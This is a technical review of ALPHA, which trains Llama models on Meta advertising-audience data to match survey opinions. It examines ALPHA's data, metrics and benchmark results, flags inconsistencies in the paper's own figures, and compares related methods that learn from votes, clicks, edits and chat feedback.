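Here n is the number of ads and d is the difference between an ad's ranks in the two orders. For Oregon and Washington, only the top two ads swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Oregon and Alabama have exactly opposite orders, so ρ is −1.

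The preprint defines d differently, as the difference between the two states' positions in each ad's ranking. That must be a mistake, because the positions only go up to about 50, so with 1.47 million ads the formula would give almost exactly 1 for every pair of states. The team's chart of the results shows a wide spread on a scale that runs below zero, so they presumably used the standard calculation.

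Next, the team measured how similarly two groups answered surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asks how people feel about the future of the United States in 2050. With invented percentages, the answers might be:

| | Very optimistic | Somewhat optimistic | Somewhat pessimistic | Very pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region 1** | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
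| **Region 2** | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest amount of movement that turns one row into the other. Moving 10% of people three steps, from one end to the other, gives a distance of 0.3. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 3, gives 0.1, so the similarity is 0.9. A shift from very to somewhat optimistic would count a third as much, which suits ordered answers. The team added up the similarities over all the questions.

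Each pair of groups now has two numbers, one for audiences and one for opinions. Across regional pairs, the correlation between these numbers was 0.87 in the 2026 paper and 0.83 in the preprint. For groups defined by age and gender, it was 0.65 in both versions. Both report the same number of ads and survey questions, so the team presumably changed how it calculated the regional figure.

The high correlation of 0.87 may rest on very few pairs. The preprint's text describes comparing states, but its chart of opinions covers regions, and the team's other regional analysis divides the country into four regions, which make only six pairs. With six independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.87 would run from about 0.2 to 0.99, and these pairs aren't independent, because each region belongs to three of them. The weaker correlation, for age and gender, probably rests on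 dozens of pairs.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that if Oregon and Washington have similar audiences, they also answer surveys similarly. It wouldn't show which ads go with which opinions. The correlation is a reason to try training a model on audiences, but the model still has to learn how an ad's content relates to a group's views.

### Four kinds of training example

The team turned the records into prompts, each with a correct response taken from the data. The prompts cover four tasks:

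| Task | What the model reads | What it should write | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an ad | Advertiser, dates, budget, keywords and a segment | The actual ad | 4.1 million |
| Predict the audience | The ad and its details, without the segment | The segment that ranked first | 5.0 million |
| Adapt an ad | An ad that did well with one segment, and the name of another | A similar ad that did well with the other segment | 20.2 million |
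| Make an ad more persuasive | An ad that did less well | A similar ad that did better | 29.2 million |

One prompt for the first task describes an ad by the bank Goldman Sachs that ran for five days in March 2021 and cost $600–699. It lists Maryland, Louisiana and Alabama as the top three states, and includes the keywords "women", "investing" and "economy", among others. The correct response is the bank's ad about the benefits of investing in Black women. A program extracted the keywords from the ad, and they reveal most of its subject, so the three states can add only a little information.

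The second task works in the other direction, from content to audience. The model reads a BuzzFeed quiz about public transport and should answer Massachusetts, New York and Vermont. For a Goldman Sachs podcast on the US deficit, the correct answer is the 55–64 age group. The correct answer includes only the top groups, so a group that barely came first looks the same as one that was far ahead. Pairwise labels also leave out how strong people's preferences are.

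The third task, which the team calls transcreation, is to adapt a message for a new audience while keeping its meaning. One example pairs two ads for the same Johnson & Johnson health report. The ad that did well with women promises a healthier and more equitable world. The one for men announces that the report is out and mentions innovation for communities, employees and the planet. The model receives the first ad with an instruction to adapt it for men, and learns to write the second.

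The fourth task, "transsuasion", is to make an ad more persuasive for the same audience. The preprint's example is less convincing here. It starts with a DoorDash ad that did poorly with people aged 25–34. The ad offers to donate a meal to a Florida food bank for each order from Sushi Maki, a Miami restaurant. The prompt is to rewrite the ad to better suit this age group's preferences and culture. The correct response is the same ad with the restaurant changed to Saucy Asian, the city to San Francisco, and the food bank to one there. None of the new wording is aimed at this age group, and the second ad may have done better only because it ran in a place with more people of that age. The team lists region among the factors it held constant in these pairs, but the example shows that this control can fail.

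Some of the examples don't involve segments. In one version of the persuasion task, the ad with the larger budget is treated as the better one, on the reasoning that marketers spend more on ads they have confidence in. This label reflects a real action, but by the advertiser rather than the audience. In three-quarters of the audience-prediction examples, the model has to predict an ad's budget or its number of impressions. In the other 1.3 million or so, it has to predict a gender, an age group or a state. These make up 2% of the whole dataset, while 85% consists of rewriting one ad as another.

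### How 1.5 million ads became over 50 million examples

The rewriting tasks pair ads from the same advertiser, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ads. An advertiser with 12 ads, the average, has 66 possible pairs, while one with 1,000 ads has 499,500. If each of ALPHA's more than 120,000 advertisers had 12 ads, there would be about 8 million pairs, but the team generated 50 million for the persuasion task alone. Most of the examples therefore probably come from advertisers with very many ads.

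The team then filtered the pairs for the persuasion task in two ways. The two ads needed a similarity above 0.7 out of 1, measured with SentenceBERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They also needed a Levenshtein distance above 15, which means that turning one text into the other takes more than 15 insertions, deletions or replacements. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that the two filters together ensure similarity, but the second works against it by removing near-copies. They count the distance in characters, whereas the preprint uses words, which makes the test much stricter. Adding "and save a forest" to a slogan would pass the character test but not the word test.

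For the adaptation task, the team found 33.4 million pairs of ads with equivalent meanings and kept those where the audience had changed. For age and gender, the target group had to rank first for the new ad but not for the old one. For states, a difference of three places was enough, so a state ranked 20th for one ad and 17th for the other would qualify. Chance could easily produce such a difference for small ads.

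One pair can also serve several tasks. The preprint uses the same two Nissan ads about national parks to show how to adapt an ad from an audience aged 35–44 to one aged 55–64, and how to turn an ad with few views into one with more. Reusing pairs gives the model many examples, but much less independent information about people than a reader might expect from the figure "50 million".

### Training the models

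The team trained the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and later added the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Meta had already tuned these models on human judgements, so ALPHA supplements ordinary alignment training with behavioural data.

The method is instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the correct responses, as in the first step of RLHF. It uses no pairwise labels or reward model. In the persuasion task, the prompt includes the less successful ad, and the model learns to imitate only the more successful one.

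Each model went through the data once, on 32 graphics processors. The preprint shows that performance levelled off after about one pass. The team mixed in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so that the models could still hold a conversation. They also added CBC, a behavioural dataset from an earlier project with some of the same researchers, because it improved performance on the training tasks. Any improvement in how the finished models answer survey questions may therefore not come from the ads alone.

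The team held out ads from some advertisers and ads published after June 2023 to test whether the models could handle unfamiliar brands and newer subjects.

### One model that responds to a segment's name

The result is one model with the same weights for everyone, with no separate reward model for each group, as in a mixture of reward models, and no stored vector for each person. It learns the probability of a text given a prompt, which may name a segment. If a developer asks the same question on behalf of women and then of men, any difference between the answers comes from that one word. The segment's name plays the same role as the hidden vector in variational preference learning, except that someone has to supply it.

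ALPHA therefore holds several profiles only in the sense that it can give different answers for different segments. A developer can ask questions and compare the answers, but can't read or correct a profile directly. The method also doesn't look for hidden groups, and couldn't do so within a segment because Meta's records contain no data on individuals. All women aged 55–64, for example, share one profile, however much they disagree.

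The data don't cover every combination of segments. Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrate their method with a ranking of Texan men, Texan women and Californian women, but Meta reports gender and state separately. If half of an ad's audience is female and half is Texan, the Texans could be all women, all men, or any mixture. A model might still guess correctly what Texan women think, but it would be combining two separate patterns or relying on what it learned in its initial training.

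It's also uncertain how much the models learned about the segments that the data do cover. The preprint reports how often they predicted an ad's top group correctly. The untrained models had five solved examples in their prompts:

| What the model predicts | Guessing | 13B model, untrained | 13B model, trained | 70B model, untrained | 70B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 45% | 63% | 57% | 62% |
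| Age group | 14% | 21% | 24% | 19% | 23% |
| State | 2% | 9% | 8% | 11% | 6% |

Training clearly improved accuracy on gender and slightly improved it on age. Accuracy on states fell, including for the 7-billion-parameter model. Less than 1% of the training examples involved predicting states, so the models had relatively little to learn from. The noise in the rankings may matter more, because training can't make the answer predictable if chance determines which small state comes first.

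## What ALPHA's results show, and how they were measured

ALPHA's main aim was to produce models whose answers to survey questions resemble those of the public and of particular groups, rather than models that can guess which state would see an ad. On its main survey benchmarks, all four ALPHA models scored higher than the chat models they started from, usually by one to five points out of 100. How much such a gain matters depends on how the scores work.

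### Two scores for survey answers

To get a distribution of answers from a model, the team lists a question's options with letters, tells the model to reply with a letter only, and looks at how probable it finds each one. Representativeness is how close this distribution is to that of the whole population. In the preprint, Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the formula from Santurkar's team, which built OpinionQA:

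representativeness = average over all questions of [1 − W(model, public) / (N − 1)]

W is the Wasserstein distance, which the team also used to compare regions. N is the number of options, so the largest possible distance is N − 1. A perfect match scores 1, which the results tables show as 100.

It is easy to score well without knowing much. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reprints an OpinionQA question about how much priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education. Of those surveyed, 53.8% answered "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". Some crude ways of answering would score as follows:

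| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answers "a top priority" | 79 |
| Gives all four answers equally often | 71 |
| Matches the public, but replaces "should not be done" with "a lower priority" | 98.7 |
| Always answers "should not be done" | 21 |

A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 79 here. A model that removes a minority view entirely loses only 1.3 points, which is close to what the smallest ALPHA model gains in total. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately whether a model still gives the rarer answers.

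Representativeness also misses errors that cancel out, as in Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example of a model that swaps two groups' preferences. The formula gives these scores:

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that are A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 80% | 20% | 40 |
| **Group 2** | 20% | 80% | 40 |
| **Everyone** | 50% | 50% | 100 |

Steerability would reveal the problem, because it compares the model's answers on behalf of a group with that group's own answers:

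steerability for group G = average over all questions of the best value, among three prompts, of [1 − W(model answering as G, G) / (N − 1)]

The prompt might tell the model to consider itself a person with a college degree. For each question, the formula uses whichever of three kinds of prompt gives the closest match. A developer couldn't make that choice without already knowing how the group answers.

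A high steerability score doesn't prove that the model responds to the group's name. In the example above, a model that ignores the name and answers A half the time for everyone scores 70 for both groups. If the groups' true rates were 55% and 45%, it would score 95. Wu and Bodhwani's remedy is to compare the steered and unsteered answers with the same group:

improvement from steering = D(unsteered model, G) − D(model answering as G, G)

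Here D is any measure of distance between two sets of answers. A positive value means that naming the group moved the model's answers closer to those of the group's members. ALPHA's main results don't include this comparison.

### The six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Contents | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys up to July 2021, with answers for 60 demographic groups | Representativeness and steerability |
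| OpinionQA-XL | 14,554 questions from 119 Pew surveys | The same |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 questions from international surveys | Average similarity to countries' answers, and skew |
| General Social Survey (GSS) | 5,026 questions that an American survey repeated between 1972 and 2018 | Representativeness, and steerability by year |
| CultureBank | 23,000 descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit | Agreement with the descriptions, as judged by GPT-4 |
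| CultureNLI | 2,700 items on whether one statement follows from another in a given culture | Agreement with American and Indian annotators |

The team built OpinionQA-XL itself by extracting questions from PDF files with text-recognition software, using GPT-4 Turbo to correct the errors, and then checking the results by hand. The set covers 104 topics, from climate change to space tourism. Its last survey is dated November 2022 in the preprint and August 2023 in the 2026 version, although the number of surveys and questions is the same in both.

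For the GSS, the model has to answer as someone from a particular year. One question asks about the courts' treatment of criminals, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues list its options alphabetically, as "about right", "not harsh enough" and "too harsh", which puts "not harsh enough" in the middle. If they also calculated distances in that order, a shift from "about right" to "too harsh" would count as two steps instead of one, and the GSS scores for such questions would be wrong for every model.

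### Gains over the original chat models

Each cell in this table gives the score of the chat model, followed by the score of the ALPHA model trained from it:

| Parameters | OpinionQA-XL, representativeness | OpinionQA-XL, steerability | Surveys from March to August 2023 | GSS, steerability by year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 83.61 → 85.15 | 79.09 → 81.95 | 82.97 → 84.42 | 74.23 → 75.01 |
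| 8 billion (Llama 3) | 83.93 → 85.16 | – | 83.65 → 84.89 | 77.79 → 78.60 |
| 13 billion | 81.18 → 85.76 | 81.11 → 83.54 | 82.97 → 84.72 | 73.73 → 76.92 |
| 70 billion | 85.08 → 86.65 | 82.40 → 83.23 | 84.92 → 85.16 | 77.18 → 81.30 |

ALPHA is ahead in all 15 comparisons, which is the best evidence in its favour. The smallest ALPHA model also narrowly beats the 70-billion-parameter chat model on representativeness, with a tenth of the parameters. But the gains are modest. On OpinionQA-XL, training removed about 9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's distance from a perfect match, and about 11% of the largest model's. The 13-billion-parameter model improved much more, by 24%, partly because its chat version started with a lower score than the 7-billion-parameter one.

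The same results raise a question about the problem ALPHA is meant to solve. For two model sizes, the team also tested the base model, which hadn't been tuned on human judgements. The chat versions were slightly more representative (81.18 against 80.45, and 83.93 against 83.71), so ordinary tuning didn't make these models less like the public overall. But a base model may be bad at following an instruction to reply with one letter, which would lower its score whatever its opinions.

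The surveys from 2023 are meant to rule out memorisation, since Meta's base models can't have been trained on results that didn't exist when their training data ended. The chat models scored about as well on these surveys as on the full set, so memorised results probably don't explain much of any model's score. ALPHA's lead is almost unchanged at 7 billion parameters, at 1.45 points, but at 70 billion it shrinks from 1.57 points to 0.24.

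However, the ALPHA models had an advantage here because their training ads presumably ran up to June 2023, when the held-out ads begin, and so overlapped in time with the surveys. The team's table nevertheless lists the same knowledge cut-off for the ALPHA models as for the base models, September 2022 for Llama 2. Opinions also change slowly, so predicting them well for the summer of 2023 may only require a good knowledge of 2021.

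### Weaker and inconsistent results

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' own table contradicts their claim that their three larger models "consistently improve across all benchmarks". The Llama 3 version of ALPHA does no better than its chat model on CultureBank, and its skew on GlobalOpinionQA worsens from 1.59 to 1.89 (lower is better). Skew presumably measures how unevenly the similarity is spread across countries. The two largest models also lose about 0.1 points on the TikTok half of CultureBank.

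The CultureBank scores look unreliable in general, because several different models have identical scores on both halves of the dataset. The Llama 3 version of ALPHA and its chat model both score 85.38 and 92.89. The smallest ALPHA model, which is based on Llama 2, and the untuned Llama 3 both score 92.39 and 95.87. Three other models, one of them trained on CultureBank, all score 85.93 and 92.08. Different models shouldn't tie to two decimal places on a dataset this large, so copying mistakes seem likely.

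On CultureNLI, Vicuna-7B, a model trained on conversations with ChatGPT, clearly outperforms the ALPHA model of the same size. It scores 55.72 against 47.14 for American annotators, and 91.45 against 43.92 for Indian ones. The 91.45 is probably an error, since GPT-4o scores only 72 and the preprint reports 56.15 for Vicuna, but Vicuna scores higher than ALPHA with either figure. ALPHA still improves on the chat models at every size on this test, and its largest model scores 73.87 for American annotators and 73.67 for Indian ones.

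Several figures in the paper's text also disagree with its main table:

| Figure in the text | Figure in the table |
|---|---|
| The smallest model gains 2.25 points in representativeness on OpinionQA-XL | 1.54 (2.25 is its gain on the original OpinionQA) |
| The 13-billion-parameter model scores 85.61 on GlobalOpinionQA, against 83.75 for its chat model | 87.31 against 84.03 |
| The same model scores 91.88 on CultureNLI, against 89.14 | 62.26 against 60.08 (US), 66.44 against 61.73 (India) |
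| With all the training data, it reaches 86.65 in representativeness | 85.76 on OpinionQA-XL (86.65 is the 70-billion-parameter model's score) |

None of these discrepancies affects which model comes out ahead. But the CultureNLI figures differ by at least 25 points, which is too much to be a rounding or typing error, so the text may describe a different version of the test.

### How certain the gains are

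The preprint's appendix contains no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. The main result, a gain of 1.54 points, probably isn't due to luck in the choice of questions. Assuming, for a rough estimate, that the improvement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error over 14,554 questions is 15/√14,554, or about 0.12 points. Even if related questions made the standard error four times as large, the gain would still be about three times its size.

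Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. In one experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million examples each, leaving out a different region of the United States each time. They then compared the models' answers with those of people in all four regions:

| Region left out | Average representativeness | Representativeness for that region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | – |
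| Northeast | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| South | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Midwest | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| West | 80.7 | 80.8 |

The team concludes that the West matters most to overall alignment. But leaving it out hurt the model's match with the South slightly more than its match with the West, so the harm didn't come specifically from missing knowledge of Westerners. Either the choice of ads matters a great deal, or scores vary by several points between runs for other reasons. The largest drop is three times the headline gain of the smallest ALPHA model. Repeating each run a few times would show how much of that drop is chance.

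The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the steerability results. The model trained on all regions scored at least 85.2 for each region on what the preprint calls representativeness, a measure of unsteered answers. No ALPHA model scored above 83.6 for steerability on the Pew questions. The comparison isn't exact, because steerability also covers groups that differ more than regions do. Still, these figures don't show that naming a group brings a model's answers closer to that group's than naming no group does.

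### The comparisons that are missing

The main table compares ALPHA with ordinary chat models, two versions of Vicuna, GPT-4o, and a few models trained on CultureBank. It includes no pluralistic method trained on pairwise labels, such as PAL or variational preference learning, so it can't show whether actions are a better source of value profiles than labels. Beating a standard chat model could mean that advertising audiences are good data, or only that almost any extra training on varied human material helps.

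Bhattacharyya and colleagues also claim that their models surpass those trained on carefully curated public opinion datasets. But the specially trained models they compare against in the table were trained on CultureBank, which describes customs such as not tipping in Japan, and none were trained on opinion surveys.

Jo trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on about 1,050 OpinionQA questions to match the full distribution of human answers to each one. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13, or about 40%. The best ALPHA model achieved a 24% reduction on OpinionQA-XL. This isn't a fair comparison, because ALPHA never trained on survey questions and the models differ. But a developer who wants survey-like answers can apparently get a larger improvement from a thousand survey questions than from 1.5 million ads.

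Jo's simplest baseline casts more doubt on ALPHA's results. Chat models tend to be overconfident, putting nearly all their probability on one option. Raising a setting called temperature spreads the probability more evenly but keeps the options in the same order, so it can't correct a model that ranks opinions wrongly. Jo chose one temperature for all questions, which alone reduced the distance to 0.17 and achieved more than half of the improvement from training.

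Training on ads could have a similar effect, by spreading a chat model's probabilities more evenly across the possible answers. Representativeness would then rise even if the model had learned nothing about anyone's views. The team could easily test this by setting each original chat model to its best temperature before comparing it with ALPHA.

Temperature may also account for some of the transfer that Jo found between topics. He trained a model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others, and nearly every combination improved on the original model. The largest improvements were between related topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology helped with questions about its place in culture. But he didn't adjust the original model's temperature before comparing it with the trained ones, and less confident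 answers would help on every topic.

The training also had side effects. After learning from OpinionQA, the model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another model, which Jo trained to match people's answers on the game show *Family Feud*, did better on MMLU but lost some creative ability. It broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without a punchline. The ALPHA preprint doesn't test general knowledge or creative writing.

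### Did the ads teach opinions or bring them out?

A chat model may learn from its initial training how older women or people in Oregon tend to answer a question, but not use that information when it replies. If so, training on ads might have made the models use what they had already learned, without teaching them much new.

The ALPHA team's results fit this explanation well. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on only 50,000 examples of making ads more persuasive, its representativeness rose from 81.18 to 84.82. Training on the full dataset, which is about a thousand times larger, raised it to 85.76, so the small sample was enough for about four-fifths of the gain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that broad alignment emerges only through large-scale training on all the tasks, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They also say that the full dataset gave the best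 results on every benchmark, but training on 50,000 examples of predicting audiences gave a score of 68.39 for CultureNLI's Indian annotators, compared with 66.44 for the full dataset.

The models also improved on subjects they could hardly have learned about from the ads. Only 28% of the topics in OpinionQA-XL overlap with those of the ads. Agreement with Indian annotators rose, although the ads were aimed at Americans. The largest model also got better at answering as someone from a given year of the GSS, which goes back to 1972, long before Facebook ads existed. The team suggests that American online audiences are cosmopolitan enough to carry information about other cultures. It seems more likely that the models' earlier training had already covered India and the 1970s, or that less confident answers raised the scores on everything.

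Models' internal activity gives stronger evidence that they contain information missing from their answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used probes, small predictors that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its answers. Across 22 demographic groups, the probes matched the distribution of human answers 52–66% better than the model's own output did. They were competitive with fine-tuning and used almost 300 times less computing power. The information appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers traced its loss to the final step, which turns internal activity into probabilities for words.

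Researchers usually train probes on the kind of answers the probes are meant to predict, so a probe may pick up some information from its training data instead of from the model. Another of the team's experiments therefore matters more. They found internal features that respond to particular demographic groups, and changing these features moved the model's answers closer to a group's views or further away. This could only have worked if the model already contained some information about those groups.

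Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the model. They started with survey questions and random guesses about how a member of a group, such as Republicans, would answer them. Changing one guess at a time, they searched for the set of answers in which an untuned model could most easily predict each answer from the others. They then put these answers into a chat model's prompt as examples and asked it new questions about the same group.

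The inferred examples worked as well as real survey answers. On OpinionQA, the chat model predicted a group's most common answer 81.9% of the time with the inferred examples and 81.0% with the real ones. On GlobalOpinionQA, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%. Both kinds of example clearly beat a prompt that only named the group. To check that consistency was responsible, the team made other sets of examples that were just as accurate but less consistent, and these scored about eight points lower on both surveys. For the inferred examples, the model was given only the group's name, so the improvement had to come from what it had learned in training.

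These experiments provide limited evidence about ALPHA. Predicting the most common answer is easier than matching a whole distribution, and a model can do it perfectly while ignoring everyone who answered differently. Mahbub and colleagues also studied other models, and neither study involved ads. The experiment with missing regions is some evidence against the idea that any ads would work, unless its differences came from chance.

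The two explanations imply different results for groups that models know little about. The inferred examples produced no significant gain for political independents, Nigerians or Russians. For Nigeria, adding four real answers to the questions where the model was least certain raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. If ALPHA mostly brings out what a model already knows, it will do least for people missing from the initial training text, for whom action data would be most useful.

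The preprint has no control experiment that could separate the explanations. The team could run one by training the same chat models on the same ads after shuffling the audience information, so that an ad popular with young women in Utah was labelled with another ad's audience. In the rewriting tasks, they would also choose at random which ad in each pair counted as better. If representativeness still rose by a point and a half, the gain would not depend on who saw which ad.

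## Other actions that models have been trained on

Advertising audiences are awkward action data because they record what Meta showed people, and the smallest unit is a segment. Other teams have trained language models on votes, clicks, edits, chat messages and purchases. With some of these sources, developers know what else a person could have done and which actions came from the same person. They can't build individual profiles without knowing which actions belong to the same person.

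| Action, and who takes it | Known alternatives | Same person seen again? | Finest profile the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing an ad (with the advertiser and Meta deciding who sees it) | None | No | A segment |
| Voting on comments, by members of an online community | Other comments in the thread | Not in public data | A community |
| Clicking or liking an answer, by users of a search engine | Ignoring it | No, if the records are anonymous | Everyone pooled |
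| Editing a draft, by the person who needs the text | Leaving it alone | Yes | A person |
| Replying to a chatbot, by its users | Accepting the answer or leaving | Yes, for regular users | A person |
| Browsing and buying, by customers | Products on the page, or unknown if only receipts survive | Yes | A person |

The last column is only an upper limit, and several of the systems below pool people whom their data could have kept apart.

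### Votes in online communities

The discussion site Reddit is divided into thousands of communities called subreddits, whose members vote on each other's comments. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) turned these votes into 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits about politics, gender, finance, history and science. Each pair has a question and two comments replying to it.

Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the team kept a pair only if the winning comment was posted later and got at least twice as many upvotes. For example, a comment from three o'clock with 50 upvotes beats one from noon with 20. If the noon comment had the 50 upvotes instead, the team would discard the pair.

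The training is direct preference optimisation with one change, which is that the subreddit's name goes in front of the question. If r/askliberal and r/Conservative prefer opposite answers, the model can learn both preferences instead of averaging them. Kumar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way and asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit:

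| Subject | Wins of the model trained with names over one trained without | Wins when given a random subreddit's name instead of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62% | 44% |
| Politics | 60% | 41% |
| Finance | 57% | 48% |
| Science | 56% | 44% |
| Gender | 55% | 46% |

The last column comes from a control much like the one that ALPHA lacks, except that the team swapped the community names when the model answered, not during training. It shows that the model's answers depend on which community it is writing for. But GPT-4 judged the answers using its own assumptions about each community, so it could have favoured stereotyped answers. Human raters also preferred the model trained with names, by 46.5% to 37.1% with the rest tied, but 42% of the raters were new to the subreddit they were judging.

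The results were weaker on real votes, where knowing the community added very little to predicting how its members voted. The team trained reward models to tell which comment had won, and adding the subreddit's name raised their accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% for politics, from 63.3% to 64.5% for gender, and by only 0.1 points for science. The name may be redundant when the question already reveals the community, and Kumar and colleagues did find that it helped less in such cases.

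In the same study, when the model only imitated winning comments, without learning from the losing ones, adding the subreddit's name made no clear difference in most subjects. ALPHA also learns by imitation, so it may not make full use of the segment names in its prompts.

Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, so ComPO averages preferences within each of 187 subreddits instead of across all of them. A member of r/Conservative who disagrees with the majority there still gets the majority's answer.

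### Clicks and likes on a search engine's answers

The Chinese search engine Baidu can show an answer from a language model above its ordinary results. For *The Real, the Better* (2024), Jiang, Yan and colleagues collected about 100,000 of these answers, each with its query and its numbers of views, clicks, likes and dislikes.

This data rarely contains pairs to compare, because many people's queries never recur and each gets one answer. The team's simpler method therefore trains a classifier to predict the reactions to a single answer, and combines them into a reward:

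(likes − dislikes) / (views + clicks)

Suppose two answers each have 1,000 views and 200 clicks. One has 60 likes and 40 dislikes, and the other has 20 likes and no dislikes. On these raw counts both score 20/1,200, or about 0.017, even though people disagree sharply about one of them and nobody objects to the other. (The formula also lowers a well-liked answer's score when more people click on it, which is odd, since the team counts clicks as a good sign.)

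Their main method, reinforcement learning with human behaviour (RLHB), trains two language models against each other instead of computing such a score. The generator receives a query and a description in words of the reaction its answer should get. The discriminator receives a query, an answer and a reaction, and estimates whether the combination is a real record from Baidu. The generator learns to write answers that the discriminator classifies as real, while the discriminator learns to detect them. The requested reaction can be good or bad during training, but Baidu always requests the best one once the system is in use.

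Baidu's trained raters judged that RLHB improved a 13-billion-parameter model's answers in 19% of comparisons and worsened them in 6%. RLHB did about as well as standard RLHF with paid annotators, and adding it after RLHF improved the answers further. GPT-4's ratings showed no significant benefit in either case. The results suggest that searchers' reactions can replace some paid judgements, but the evaluation didn't measure whether searchers clicked or liked more.

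RLHB has no input describing the user. The generator's target can be "many likes" but not "many likes from people who want a short answer", so it is the same for all of Baidu's users, as it would be with a reward model fitted to pooled labels.

### Edits and samples of someone's own writing

When someone edits a model's draft before sending it, she reveals both what she rejected and what she wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE for learning from such edits, and an algorithm called CIPHER that does so without retraining the model. For each new document, CIPHER works as follows:

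1. It finds the most similar documents that the user has worked on before and retrieves the preferences stored with them, such as "bullet points, brief".
2. The language model merges these into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft, and the algorithm counts how many fragments of text she inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If she changed a lot, the language model writes a new description that would explain her edits, and CIPHER stores it. If she changed little, CIPHER stores the description it had just used, because a model asked to explain an almost unedited draft would conclude that she has no preferences.

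The result is a written profile that the user can read and correct. The profile also varies with the situation, so it can keep her casual style with friends separate from her formal style with her manager.

In tests with 200 documents per task, CIPHER's output needed less editing than that of the alternatives. But GPT-4 played the user, following preferences the researchers had written, such as keeping emails to friends informal and leaving out the closing line. Real people also edit for other reasons, such as to fix a wrong date or add a phrase their manager insists on. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which studies doctors' edits to clinical notes, points out that Gao and colleagues' simulation used no observations of real editing. It also warns against treating every edit by a clinician as correct.

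Developers with a large archive of edits can instead retrain the model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One trains the model to imitate the edited versions, and the other treats each edited version as preferred to its draft, which turns the edit into a pairwise label. The paper also notes that the people who made the edits may not be the people who later use the model. If half of the editors delete every greeting and the other half add one, a model trained on all the edits without the editors' names can't learn who wants a greeting. A reward model trained on everyone's labels has the same problem.

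People can also just show the model what they want. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), trains a model on a few samples of a user's writing and treats them as better than the model's own attempts. In a user study, participants chose some email-writing tasks, wrote examples, and then compared emails from several methods:

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
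|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Ordinary imitation of the samples | 55.5% |
| Samples placed in the prompt | 51.6% |
| A prompt that the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| No personal information | 27.3% |

The people whom the models were imitating made these judgements, which is rare in this field. The prompts that participants wrote did worse than every method that used samples of their writing, so participants apparently showed their preferences better than they described them. Strictly, the samples aren't action data, because people wrote them for the study. Emails that someone had already sent would be action data, and a developer could use them the same way.

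### Follow-up messages

Most chatbot users never edit a draft or press a rating button, but many complain. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. They expressed satisfaction in only 1.25%. If a user leaves without commenting, the record doesn't show whether they were satisfied or gave up.

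A 2026 method turns these messages into training data without asking anyone to label them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compute how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer, with and without knowing the user's next message. The score for a word is

log [ P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation) ]

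and training makes words with negative scores less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that she wanted only one word. If the probability of "water" was 30% before the objection and 3% after it, the score is −2.3, and the model learns to stop sooner. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would barely move and the model would learn almost nothing from the exchange.

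The team tried this in two ways, and comparing them shows that averaging depends on the data, not the algorithm. They first pooled 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Training Qwen3-8B, an open model, on this pool raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on an unselected sample of the same size raised it to 50.7. Both gains are small improvements towards one shared target.

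Then they applied the method to one simulated user at a time. For a user who liked concise, casual answers, a smaller model's answers beat those of its untrained version over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and over 95% after 200. When the team reversed the user's preferences, the model's answers soon changed to match. This helps if one person changes her mind, but it also suggests that two people with opposite tastes couldn't share these weights, because each would keep undoing what the model had learned from the other. The same language model served as both the simulated user and the judge, so real people might be harder to learn from.

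Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to serve many real users with one model. A language model summarises each person's past conversations in a written persona. In one version, the model rewrites an answer using the user's follow-up, and training favours the rewrite over the original. In the other, a reward model scores 64 possible answers according to the persona, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Both versions include the persona in the training prompt.

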